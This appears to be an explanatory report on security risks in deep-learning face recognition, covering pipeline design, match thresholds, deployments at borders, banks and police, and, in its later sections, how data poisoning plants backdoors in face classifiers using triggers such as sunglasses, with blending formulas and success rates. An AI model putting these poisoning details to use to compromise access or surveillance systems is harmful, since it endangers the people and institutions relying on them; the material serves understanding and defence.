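# Security risks of deep-learning face classification and face recognition in biometric systems

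## How a face system turns an image into a decision

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in photographs or video to establish who a person is. It comes in two forms. Verification (1:1) compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification (1:N) compares a face with a gallery, the stored records of everyone enrolled. Police use it when they try to name a person in a photograph.

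In the first attempts at face recognition, in the 1960s, Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had a person mark the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the hairline on each photograph so that a computer could compare the distances between the marks. Today's systems use deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune these weights on example images instead of writing rules. This change made face recognition accurate enough for phones, banks and borders. However, nobody can check what a network does by reading through it, and many developers get their training data, or whole trained models, from somebody else.

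### Five stages

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on face systems, describes a typical system as a chain of five stages, three of them neural networks and two ordinary code. Image sizes vary between products, so the figures below come from the survey's test system. Suppose an employee steps up to a camera at an office door.

The first network, the face detector, receives the camera image scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. For each face in the image, it returns four numbers that define a box around the face and ten that locate five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system then uses ordinary geometry to rotate, scale and crop the image so that the landmarks fall in the same standard places, even if the employee tilted her head or stood too far back. The aligned face image is 112 by 112 pixels.

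The liveness detector, which many papers call an antispoofer, comes third. It decides whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a live person or is a fake, such as a printed photograph or a replayed video. It receives a somewhat larger crop of the face, 224 by 224 pixels, and returns one score for "live" and one for "fake". If the "fake" score is higher, the system ends the attempt.

A face that passes goes on to the feature extractor. An aligned face image of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 values, which the extractor reduces to a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. The list carries usable information about identity only as a whole, when compared with another such list; no single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. A template is an embedding that a system stores for later comparison.

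The last stage, the matcher, contains no neural network. It computes the similarity between the new embedding and the template from the employee's enrolment, and opens the door if the similarity is high enough. Enrolment uses the same stages, except that at the end the system saves the embedding instead of comparing it.

Real products often have more parts. Patrick Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026) also describes a quality check that can send the user back for a better picture. Grother runs the face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

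Two features of this chain matter for security. First, each stage works on the previous stage's output, so if the detector misplaces the landmarks, the extractor receives a crooked face and produces a poor embedding. Second, only the liveness detector checks whether a face is live. The extractor can produce a good embedding from a good printed photograph of the right employee, so the system relies on the liveness detector to reject the photograph.

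### Fixed classes and open sets

An older and simpler way to build the recognition part is to use a face classifier, which sorts a face into one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research on attacks assumed this design. A classifier trained on photographs of forty employees has forty outputs, one per employee, and picks the one with the highest score. Classifiers suit some jobs well, such as liveness detection, which uses two classes, and age-band estimation, which can use five or ten.

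A plain classifier is awkward for recognising people because it needs a separate output for each enrolled person. If it covers forty employees and another joins, the developers have to add an output and train it again. A passport authority with millions of holders would have to retrain constantly. A plain classifier also has no output for "none of these", so it will identify a stranger as one of the enrolled people.

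Modern biometric systems therefore use open-set recognition, which compares faces of people the network never saw in training by measuring how similar their embeddings are. To enrol the new employee, the system stores one more template without changing the network. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make a model forget chosen people, points out that deleting their photographs and retraining from scratch does not achieve this, because the retrained model can still recognise them, as it does everyone else it has never seen.

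According to Le Roux and colleagues, most earlier studies of backdoors in face recognition attacked classifiers with fixed classes, and usually studied one component in isolation. Researchers probably chose classifiers because success is easy to define as the number of altered images assigned to a chosen class. An open-set system has no class for the victim, so the attacker has to make two embeddings fall close together, one of which may belong to a person who enrolled long after training ended. A high success rate against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a door lock or a border gate.

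### How training arranges faces on a sphere

Developers train open-set extractors on a classification task. They collect photographs of many people (Öztürk and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of identities in the largest datasets) and train the network to assign each photograph to the right person's class. They then discard the class outputs and keep the part of the network that produces the embeddings, because the task serves only to arrange the embeddings usefully.

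An embedding is like an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. The system scales every arrow to length one, so only its direction matters. The real sphere has 512 dimensions instead of three, but angles work the same way. During training, each person in the dataset also has a direction, and the network classifies a photograph correctly when its arrow is closer to the direction of the person shown than to anyone else's.

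Plain classification only requires a photograph to be closer to the correct person than to anyone else, even if the difference is tiny. This is enough to sort known people, but it doesn't separate strangers' faces well. Large-margin training penalizes the correct answer by a fixed amount, called the margin, so the photograph has to match the correct person more closely. In the two best-known versions, ArcFace adds the margin to the angle, while CosFace subtracts it from the cosine of the angle.

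Suppose the margin is 30 degrees, and a photograph lies 50 degrees from its own person's direction and 70 degrees from the nearest other person's. Plain classification would already label it correctly. With the margin, training treats the 50 degrees as 80, so the other person's direction counts as closer. The weights keep changing until the photograph is within 40 degrees of its own person's direction or the other direction has moved far enough away. Over millions of photographs, this groups each person's images into a tight cluster and moves different people's clusters apart.

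Such a sphere has plenty of room for this. Two directions picked at random in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically within about 0.04 of zero. This is why even a fairly modest similarity between two embeddings can be strong evidence that they come from the same person. Face embeddings are not random directions, however, and those of relatives in particular end up near each other.

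### Similarity, the threshold and two kinds of error

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of the arrow. With arrows of length one, the bottom of the fraction disappears. The result runs from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones. Some systems compute a distance instead, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed, since a small distance means a large similarity.

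The match rule is then a single comparison. The system declares a match if

cos(*a*, *b*) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. Öztürk and colleagues print several pairs of photographs of one person from separate occasions, and their similarities lie between 0.62 and 0.74.

These scores can be interpreted only on the scale of the model that produced them. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four commercial algorithms. A 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match on its scale because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave a higher score, 0.562, but the match failed. A third algorithm uses a scale on which 6,803.72 is a strong match.

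To choose a threshold, engineers run the model on many pairs of face images from different people and measure the share that score above each possible value. This share is the false match rate (FMR), because the system would wrongly accept those pairs as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects. At an office door, a false match lets a stranger in, and a false non-match keeps an employee out.

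Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more employees, while lowering it admits more of both. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some pairs of different people, such as twins, score as high as some genuine pairs. This is why Grother said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state the accuracy of a face algorithm, and why NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) plots the false non-match rate (FNMR) against the false match rate (FMR) for each algorithm. A vendor's claim of "99.9 percent accuracy" omits at least one of these two rates.

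The system's owner chooses the threshold based on the consequences of each type of error. According to Grother, Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, and warns that the probability of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. A phone can use a strict threshold because its owner can type a passcode if the face check rejects them.

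An FMR also holds only for the kind of image used to measure it. Grother shows that very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between different people. If the owner set the threshold using sharp portraits, such images can push the false match rate above the specified value. Grother advises keeping them out of the network.

### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

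A false match rate of one in a million is fairly safe for a phone, because a stranger who picks it up is compared with the owner's template only once or a handful of times. The same rate is less safe for identification, because every search compares a face with all the templates in the gallery.

Take an FMR of one in a million per comparison and a gallery of one million templates, and search for a person who is not in it. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

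1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent. With twelve million templates, the size of the largest gallery in NIST's tests, the expected number is twelve and a search with no false match at all becomes a rarity.

The assumption that comparisons are independent is convenient but not quite true. One blurred search image may score high against hundreds of people, and another against none. The average is still one false match per search, but the errors cluster, so fewer searches produce false matches and those that do return longer lists of wrong people. Grother adds that twins and siblings in the gallery, and clerical errors that file one person under two names, also produce high scores between supposedly different people.

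Operators of large galleries respond by setting a much stricter threshold. NIST reports a false positive rate per search instead of per comparison. This is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. A common setting is 0.3 percent. For a gallery of twelve million, that corresponds, on the same simple assumptions, to an FMR of about one in four billion per comparison. The stricter threshold also makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery.

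Police investigators often set no threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores. If the person in the search image is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong. In Grother's terms, the algorithm then has a false alarm rate of 100 percent, and a human reviewer has to reject every candidate to avoid a false match.

### How accurate the best systems are

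The standard public evaluation of face recognition algorithms is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which takes submissions from developers worldwide. It covers only recognition because NIST split it off from the older Face Recognition Vendor Test and moved image analysis into a separate programme.

In early 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported verification results for pairs of border-crossing photographs. With the FMR fixed at one in a million, the algorithm ranked 112th of about 350 had an FNMR of 0.0108, meaning it wrongly rejected about one genuine pair in 93. The order at the top changes often. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported new leaders in September and continuing differences in error between demographic groups. In *New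 NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, Singal (2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose up the identification table the same month.

Identification is harder, but the best algorithms still make few errors. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of results from before the test changed its name, reports that the best algorithm missed 0.12 percent of searches in a gallery of twelve million police mugshots, with the false positive rate held to 0.3 percent. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65 percent. More recently, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier that ranked first in the twelve-million test this August, says that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs fell by more than 40 percent in a year. This figure is relative and self-reported,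 but it is consistent with the long decline in error rates in NIST's data.

Products differ a good deal in accuracy, however. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which describes somewhat older results, reports that only 45 of 105 identification algorithms were more than 99 percent accurate on good mugshots, the easiest kind of image, in a gallery of 1.6 million.

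Searches for Grother's own face illustrate the progress. He enrolled his 2004 portrait among those of twelve million other people and searched with later photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked him first with a high score when he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or had turned his head 60 degrees from the camera. In 2026, algorithms did the same with a full profile. They still fail on a few pictures, including one for which he did not appear among the first fifty candidates.

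Aging is harder to handle, especially in young people. In a NIST test on a gallery of 1.6 million travellers, a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI failed to identify 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men who had enrolled in their early teens and came back ten years later.

All these figures describe people who are not trying to cheat. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that its lowest error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Testers measure the false match rate by pairing photographs of different people who have made no effort to look like each other. A real impostor may bring a photograph of the victim, which for most people is easy to find with a short search. His chance of success then depends on the liveness detector and hardly at all on the one-in-a-million figure. Grother writes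 that face search will succeed every time given a recent leading algorithm, a reasonably recent photograph of the person in the database, and an unmanipulated search image of fair quality. He lists attacks among the caveats.

Some attackers target the neural networks instead of the camera. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training. It appears only under conditions the attacker chose, such as when somebody wears a particular pair of glasses. The model can perform normally on all other faces, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. An adversarial example is a face or image that an attacker has altered so that an untampered model misjudges it. Deep learning systems in general share this weakness. In face systems, the alteration can be something a person wears, such as a printed mask.

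## Where face systems are used and what an attacker can reach

How practical such an attack is depends on where the face system runs. Glasses that activate a backdoor may go unnoticed at an unattended office door, but they are of little use at a passport desk if the officer asks the traveller to take them off. It also matters who owns the camera, where the model came from, and whether the attacker wants the system to recognise a face or miss it.

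### Phones, bank accounts and doors

The most familiar use is unlocking a phone, which Apple has offered on iPhones as Face ID since 2017. The phone compares the face it captures with its owner's template, stored in protected hardware on the phone. Apple also designs the camera and the model, so an outsider has few places to interfere. A thief who has the phone can try a photograph or a mask in private, but only until a few failures trigger the passcode requirement.

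Banks use verification to open accounts remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document, then takes a selfie or a short video, and the system compares the two faces. It may also ask her to blink or turn her head to show that she is live. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) lists remote account opening and airport identity checks among the uses that call for strict thresholds. The bank often buys the comparison from a specialist company or a cloud service. It has no earlier template of the applicant, so it depends on her for the reference picture. A fraudster can therefore put his own photograph on a forged document and pass the face comparison even when the system works correctly.

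Face recognition also controls doors in offices, universities and housing estates. At some doors, a person first presents a card, and the system then compares their face with one template. At others, the system compares the face with every enrolled template and opens the door if any of them match, which makes it a small identification system. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a random stranger has about one chance in 1,000 of getting in.

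Companies seldom publish figures that an outsider could check, so the scale of these private uses is hard to state. A small survey suggests that users do run into errors. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, questioned 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used a face recognition system. Among those users, 35 said a system had mistaken them for someone else, and 59 said one had failed to recognise them. The survey gives no error rate, because users reported only whether each error had ever happened, and even one failure in years of daily use would count.

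### Borders

Better figures are available for government systems. The European Union's Entry/Exit System registers non-EU travellers on short stays. It operates in 29 European countries and stores each traveller's name, travel document data, fingerprints and facial image, along with the date and place of every entry and exit, according to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026). The roll-out ended on 10 April 2026, according to *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases.

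By that day the system had registered more than 52 million entries and exits, according to the Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) put the total at more than 160 million on 21 August, which works out at roughly 800,000 crossings a day since April. In late September the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) gave 210 million, though they are all called entries in its headline.

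At this scale, even a good system fails for many genuine travellers. If it failed for one in a hundred, officers would have to clear about 8,000 people a day by other means, such as fingerprints or a look at the passport. A failed comparison therefore can't count as proof of fraud, and an impostor whom the system rejects may still persuade the officer.

The 70,000 refusals of entry in the September report do not measure how many impostors the face check caught, because officers refuse entry for many reasons. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* mentions weak justification for the visit and expired or fraudulent documents.

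The border check involves both kinds of comparison. The system can verify a returning registered traveller against her own record, and it can search the existing records to check whether someone who appears to be new has already registered under another name.

### Police searches and live watchlists

The national gallery that British police use for searches of stored photographs holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to *Summary* (2025), a government account of tests on the search algorithm. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records. Police forces run more than 25,000 searches a month, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

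The search images typically come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media. Police have no control over the lighting, the angle or what the suspect was wearing, but they have time to check the result. A trained operator looks through the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any confirmed match. Police treat the match as intelligence that needs other support, not as evidence.

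With a live watchlist, by contrast, police choose whom they are looking for, set up a camera in a street and compare every passing face with the list. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using this method in March 2026, according to POST. In London, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports more than 2,100 arrests to date and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

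Most of these cameras have been temporary, with officers close by. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a newer setup: police fix cameras to lampposts and monitor them remotely while officers wait on the ground. During a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon, over 470,000 people passed these cameras and police made 173 arrests. The force plans to install them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

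One session in Manchester shows how strict the threshold has to be. According to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), the system scanned 34,400 faces in under four and a half hours on 29 December 2025 and compared each with a watchlist of 8,684, for a total of about 299 million comparisons. A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, safe enough for a phone, would have produced roughly 300 false matches. Officers recorded 11 alerts, none of them false, and made three arrests.

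Misses are much harder to count. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that the London force uses and found that, at police settings, it had an 89 percent chance of identifying a person on the watchlist, so it would miss about one in nine. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match, which protects the public's privacy but also means the figures don't include wanted people it misses. The low number of false alerts is good evidence that the system rarely flags the wrong person, but it doesn't show how many people evade it.

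### Age checks

Age estimation uses a face classifier, or a network that estimates age in years. It does not identify the person, so it needs no gallery or enrolment. Since July 2025 British law has required websites that carry pornography to check visitors' ages effectively, and the regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimation as one of several methods. The visitor looks into a phone or laptop camera, often after a liveness check, and the site grants access if the estimated age is high enough. Because estimates can be off by several years, a site may require an estimated age of, say, 25 for access to material for over-18s.

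A child trying to pass a facial age check has an easier task than a bank fraudster, because almost any adult's face will work, while the fraudster needs the face of one particular customer. If a willing older friend takes the check for the child, the network correctly classifies the face as an adult's.

### The uses side by side

The table gives the usual arrangement for each use, though individual products differ. The last column names the error in the recognition or classification step. Where the camera is unattended, an attacker who shows a fake face also needs the liveness detector to accept it.

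| Use | Comparison | Do staff watch the capture? | Who owns the camera? | Who supplies the model? | Error that helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | 1:1 | No | The phone's owner, but a thief may hold it | The phone maker | False match |
| Remote bank check | 1:1, selfie against document | Usually not | The applicant, who may be the attacker | A specialist company or cloud service | False match |
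| Border gate | 1:1, sometimes also 1:N | Yes, or staff stand nearby | The state | A contractor | False match for a borrowed passport; a miss for a second identity |
| Building access | 1:N, or 1:1 with a card | Sometimes | The building's operator | Usually the device maker or its supplier | False match with anyone enrolled |
| Police search of stored photos | 1:N | No | Often a shop, a householder or a passer-by | In Britain's national database, Cognitec | A miss |
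| Live watchlist | 1:N | Officers nearby or on a remote screen | The police | In London and South Wales, NEC | A miss |
| Age estimation | Classification | No | The visitor | Usually a specialist company | An estimate that is too high |

### What each point of entry demands

An attacker's earliest opportunity to interfere with a face system is its training data. An attacker can plant a backdoor there without touching the finished product, but must alter some of the photographs or labels before the developer trains the network, and must predict the training well enough for the hidden behaviour to take hold. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of attack far from feasible because outsiders seldom know or control the data behind a commercial system. They were arguing for their own attack, which avoids this problem, but their point is sound for an outsider targeting a particular system. It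 is weaker for a contractor who collects or labels the photographs, or for someone who offers a tampered dataset to any developer willing to download it.

An attacker who supplies the model has much more control, because they can choose its training data or directly change the weights of a sound model. This takes expertise, and someone has to install the model. A small maker of door locks that downloads a free feature extractor is probably more exposed than a police force that buys from an established company. But the police have more to lose from one bad supplier, because every British force searches the national database with the same algorithm. Whenever a buyer replaces an algorithm, it has to trust a new set of weights. The Home Office has already bought a replacement for the police algorithm, after tests found that in some circumstances the old one was more likely to return wrong candidates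 from certain demographic groups.

An attack at enrolment requires an accomplice whom the system's owner allows to register a face. In a scenario Chen and colleagues describe, a student enrols at a university while wearing a specially designed pattern, then sells copies of the pattern to people who want to get in. The student needs no access to the training data and no knowledge of the model. Close supervision of enrolment makes the attack harder, so a custody photograph taken by a police officer offers much less opportunity than a door system that accepts a picture uploaded from home. A related method, face morphing, blends photographs of two or more people into one picture that may match each of them. It suits any procedure in which applicants bring their own photograph, but the attacker needs pictures of everyone who will share the identity.

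An attacker who has broken into the database or obtained a leaked copy can use a stored template if he can turn it back into a face that the system will accept. In many studies the attacker also submits faces of his choice to the same feature extractor and trains a second network on the resulting templates to do the conversion. If he can also write to the database, he can more simply replace the victim's template with his own. A break-in at a bank or an employer can expose thousands of people, whereas a template on a phone exposes only its owner.

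Kim and colleagues regard such a leak as a stronger assumption than access to match scores. Some commercial services return a score for how closely a submitted face resembles an enrolled one. An attacker can submit a series of faces and use the scores to estimate the victim's template, without a photograph of the victim. This attack is black-box, meaning that it requires no knowledge of the model's internals, whereas in a white-box attack the attacker has the model itself. The practical limit is the number of queries. Many earlier methods needed between 4,000 and 300,000, which costs money, runs into the provider's rate limits and can leave a recognisable pattern in its records. A more recent attack worked with only 100 queries against commercial services set to moderate thresholds, and Kim and colleagues used the same number at strict thresholds. A phone that only unlocks or stays locked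 reveals far less, as does a bank that does not disclose the score.

The camera signal is the entry point that takes the least preparation to attack. For a presentation attack, the attacker needs a picture of the victim and something to show it with. Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023) note in *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* that social media is a plentiful source of pictures, and that a printed photograph takes little skill while a convincing wax or silicone mask takes a lot. Designing a patch or sticker that misleads the feature extractor takes computing power and usually a substitute model, because the attacker rarely has the real one. Many such designs work for only one pair of attacker and victim. An injection attack requires control of the device or of the connection between the camera and the software, but the attacker does not have to make a realistic physical object.

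Maple and colleagues sort the threats slightly differently, into presentation, template, model, hardware, and transmission or storage threats. They call presentation and model threats by far the most persistent. Their evidence is 233 papers selected from about 22,000 search results for 2018 to 2021, so it shows what researchers studied rather than how often criminals used each method. They also say that some of the most severe threats don't require great technical skill, which is easier to accept because anyone can print a photograph.

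An attacker often has to combine these entry points. A backdoor in the feature extractor helps a burglar only when someone stands at the door, wearing the trigger if there is one. That person's face must first pass the detector and the liveness check. Someone who steals a template still has to reconstruct a face from it and then present or inject that face.

### How the setting narrows the choice

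The remote bank check gives an attacker the most freedom at the camera. The phone belongs to him, so he can hold it up to a screen, adjust the light or replace the camera's signal, and no employee is there to see him. The bank can look for signs of tampering only in the data his device sends. At a border, the state owns the equipment, and an officer can ask a traveller to remove glasses or a hat, or to step back and try again. This makes any attack that depends on a visible object risky. An attacker there would do better with an attack the officer cannot see, such as a passport photograph that blends two faces or a backdoor that needs no trigger.

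The consequences of failure differ just as much. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred attempts. A fraudster who makes 100 applications to different banks from home has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and nobody connects them. A traveller with a borrowed passport has a 1 percent chance on his only attempt and will very probably be questioned by the police. An attack that rarely works in the laboratory can therefore still be profitable online, even if it is useless at an airport.

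The attacker's aim also depends on how the system is used. A payment check protects an account by recognising its owner, so a thief has to impersonate the owner and gains nothing by going unrecognised. With a live watchlist, a wanted person succeeds if the system raises no alert, so he doesn't need to resemble anyone else. Maple and colleagues call this concealment, though the more common term is evasion. Evasion is generally easier than impersonation because the face can differ from its own template in any way, whereas impersonation requires a close match to one particular template. Sunglasses and a turned head may be enough against an older algorithm, although a full mask on a warm day may attract officers' attention.

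At a border, the same attacker may benefit from either a false match or a missed match. A man who travels on his brother's passport needs a false match. If officers have refused him entry under his own name and he returns with new documents, he needs the search of existing records to miss him. Raising the match threshold makes the first attack harder and the second easier, so an operator that wants to stop both cannot rely on one setting for both comparisons.

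Wearable triggers are best suited to an unattended office door. Employees wear glasses, scarves and headphones, any of which could carry a trigger pattern, and an intruder can get in by matching any enrolled person. The door's owner may also know little about where the model came from. Many backdoor studies assume a similar situation, in which the attacker can influence the model in advance and then appear in front of the camera unchallenged.

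## Backdoors planted in face classifiers through training data

An attacker can influence a model by tampering with its training photographs, a method called data poisoning. Most studies of this method have used face classifiers with fixed classes.

### From a pair of glasses to a backdoor

In the earlier example, a company trains a classifier on photographs of forty employees. A contractor who collects the pictures might want the system to recognise anyone wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as the director. The sunglasses are the trigger, and the director is the target class.

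A contractor who supplies a company's training images can plant a backdoor using a particular pair of sunglasses. He adds the sunglasses to a fraction of the images, either by photographing various employees in them or by pasting them in digitally, and labels those images as the director. The company then trains its network as usual. Months later, an intruder wearing the same sunglasses may be identified as the director and let in.

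This works because training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the pictures. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write that total as two sums:

Σ ℓ(θ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, *x*′ⱼ, *t*)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The first sum runs over the clean photographs *x*ᵢ with their correct names *y*ᵢ, and the second over the poisoned photographs *x*′ⱼ, all of which carry the target's name *t*. Nothing in the training software distinguishes the two groups. The poisoned photographs show many different faces but the same sunglasses, so the network can reduce its error on them by associating the sunglasses with the director. Nobody wears the sunglasses in the clean photographs, so this association hardly changes the network's ordinary accuracy.

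For pasting in a trigger, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, give a simple blending formula. A mask marks the pixels that the trigger covers. If *x* is the clean image and *k* the picture of the trigger, the poisoned image *x*′ at each pixel is

*x*′ = *x* outside the mask,

*x*′ = α*k* + (1 − α)*x* inside the mask,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Consider one pixel on the skin below the eye, with a red value of 180 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The sunglasses have a red value of 40 at that point. With α = 0.2, the poisoned pixel gets 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 180 = 152, which is slightly darker skin. With α = 1 it gets 40, and the lens is opaque. The same calculation applies to green and blue. An attacker can thus use a faint trigger in the training images, where a person might look through them, and the real object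 in front of the camera.

### Wrong names and right names

The contractor's method is changed-label poisoning, because the altered pictures are labeled with the wrong person's name. Its weakness is that anyone who opens the director's folder will see pictures of other people, all wearing purple sunglasses.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids false labels by altering only photographs that really show the director and leaving his name on them. However, the network can already recognise the director by his face, so it is unlikely to learn to rely on anything else in the picture.

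Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories and trained a classifier to tell the ten apart. They wanted the classifier to mistake one volunteer, when wearing sunglasses, for another volunteer, the target. In the simplest version of the attack, they added pictures of the target in sunglasses to the target's own class in the training data. This never worked for four of the five pairs of volunteers. For the fifth pair, it worked in 35 to 82 percent of attempts, depending on the number of added pictures, but that target seems to have been a special case. Even without the added pictures, the classifier mistook the other volunteer in sunglasses for the target 26 percent of the time, probably because the target's everyday glasses looked similar to the sunglasses.

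A more elaborate version did much better. The researchers made small changes to the pixels of the target's photographs, without putting any sunglasses into the training data. They calculated the changes so that training on the altered photographs would push the weights in the same direction as training on wrongly labelled pictures of the intruder in sunglasses. With 5 or 10 percent of the target's photographs altered, and the larger of two limits on how far a pixel could change, the attack succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of attempts for all five pairs, but the alterations were visible on close inspection. With the smaller limit, success ranged from 0 to 98 percent, though smoothing the changes raised one of the weaker cases from 52 to 98 percent. The attacker in these experiments knew the design of the victim's network and had photographs of the intruder wearing the object, so the method requires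 more than a careless contractor could supply.

Older clean-label methods, developed on pictures of ordinary objects, often fail on faces. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) tested two of them on a set of 62 public figures and got average success rates of 11 and 25 percent, compared with 100 percent for two simple changed-label attacks. On a larger set of 270 people, the same two clean-label methods averaged 49 and 68 percent. One likely reason for the lower rates on the smaller set is that a clean-label attack can alter only the target's own photographs, and each person had 72 pictures in that set, compared with 500 in the larger one.

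### The first experiments with glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues were among the first to poison a face classifier. Their dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from online videos. The simulated attacker did not know the network or the rest of the training data. An attempt counted as a success only if the network's confidence exceeded 85 percent.

In the first experiment, five copies of one person's photograph, each with a little random noise, were added to the training data under someone else's name. In ten repetitions, the network always gave the wrong name for that photograph and for new noisy copies of it. But the backdoor worked only on that photograph and near-copies of it.

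To make a backdoor that anybody could use, the researchers needed a pattern shared by many faces. Blending random coloured noise over whole pictures gave a success rate of 97 percent with 115 poisoned images. Because a person in front of a camera cannot cover the whole image with noise, the researchers also tried glasses. Pasting a medium-sized pair onto 57 faces gave a success rate of around 90 percent. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent, the same as for an untampered network.

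The 57 poisoned images are a tiny share of a 600,000-image dataset, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images under the target's name, because each person had about 470 photographs on average. When the trigger was blended in faintly, the attack still needed only 57 images with purple sunglasses, but with large black-rimmed glasses that number gave a success rate of just 7 percent. The sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, the success rate exceeded 90 percent for every pattern tested.

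All of these tests used digital images. For a physical test, five friends of the researchers put on real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the researchers photographed them from five angles. For each friend, they trained networks on poisoned pictures of other people only, so the friend's face was new to the network. For the attack to work, the training data had to include real photographs of people in the glasses as well as digitally edited pictures. With 40 poisoned pictures, two of the five friends passed as the target in every sunglasses photograph. The other three never reached 100 percent, even with 200 pictures. Reading glasses worked less well, and for some people only one photograph in five succeeded.

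### Everyday objects as triggers

Wenger and colleagues examined physical triggers much more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. Of these, 535 had no trigger and 2,670 had one of seven objects that anyone can buy. The team then adapted three standard networks, already trained on other faces, to tell the ten volunteers apart, using a poison rate of 25 percent.

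The table shows how often each network classified test photographs containing the trigger as the target. An untampered network with ten classes would do so about 10 percent of the time by chance. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the attacker could contribute photographs for only 10 of 75 people and the target was one of the other 65.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, attacker supplies 10 of 75 classes |
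|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | Not tested |

All of the seven objects except the earrings worked well. The earrings seemed to work fairly well on DenseNet, but that network's accuracy on clean photographs fell to 63 percent, so its owner would have noticed the problem.

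Earrings are less effective triggers because people wear them away from the middle of the face, and a map of which parts of the picture influenced the network's decision showed that it relied on that area. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised the attack's success rate from 69 to 99 percent. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99 to 81 percent, and moving the bandana off lowered it from 98 to 72 percent. For the attack to work reliably, an attacker therefore has to wear the trigger on the face itself, which is where a guard or border officer looks.

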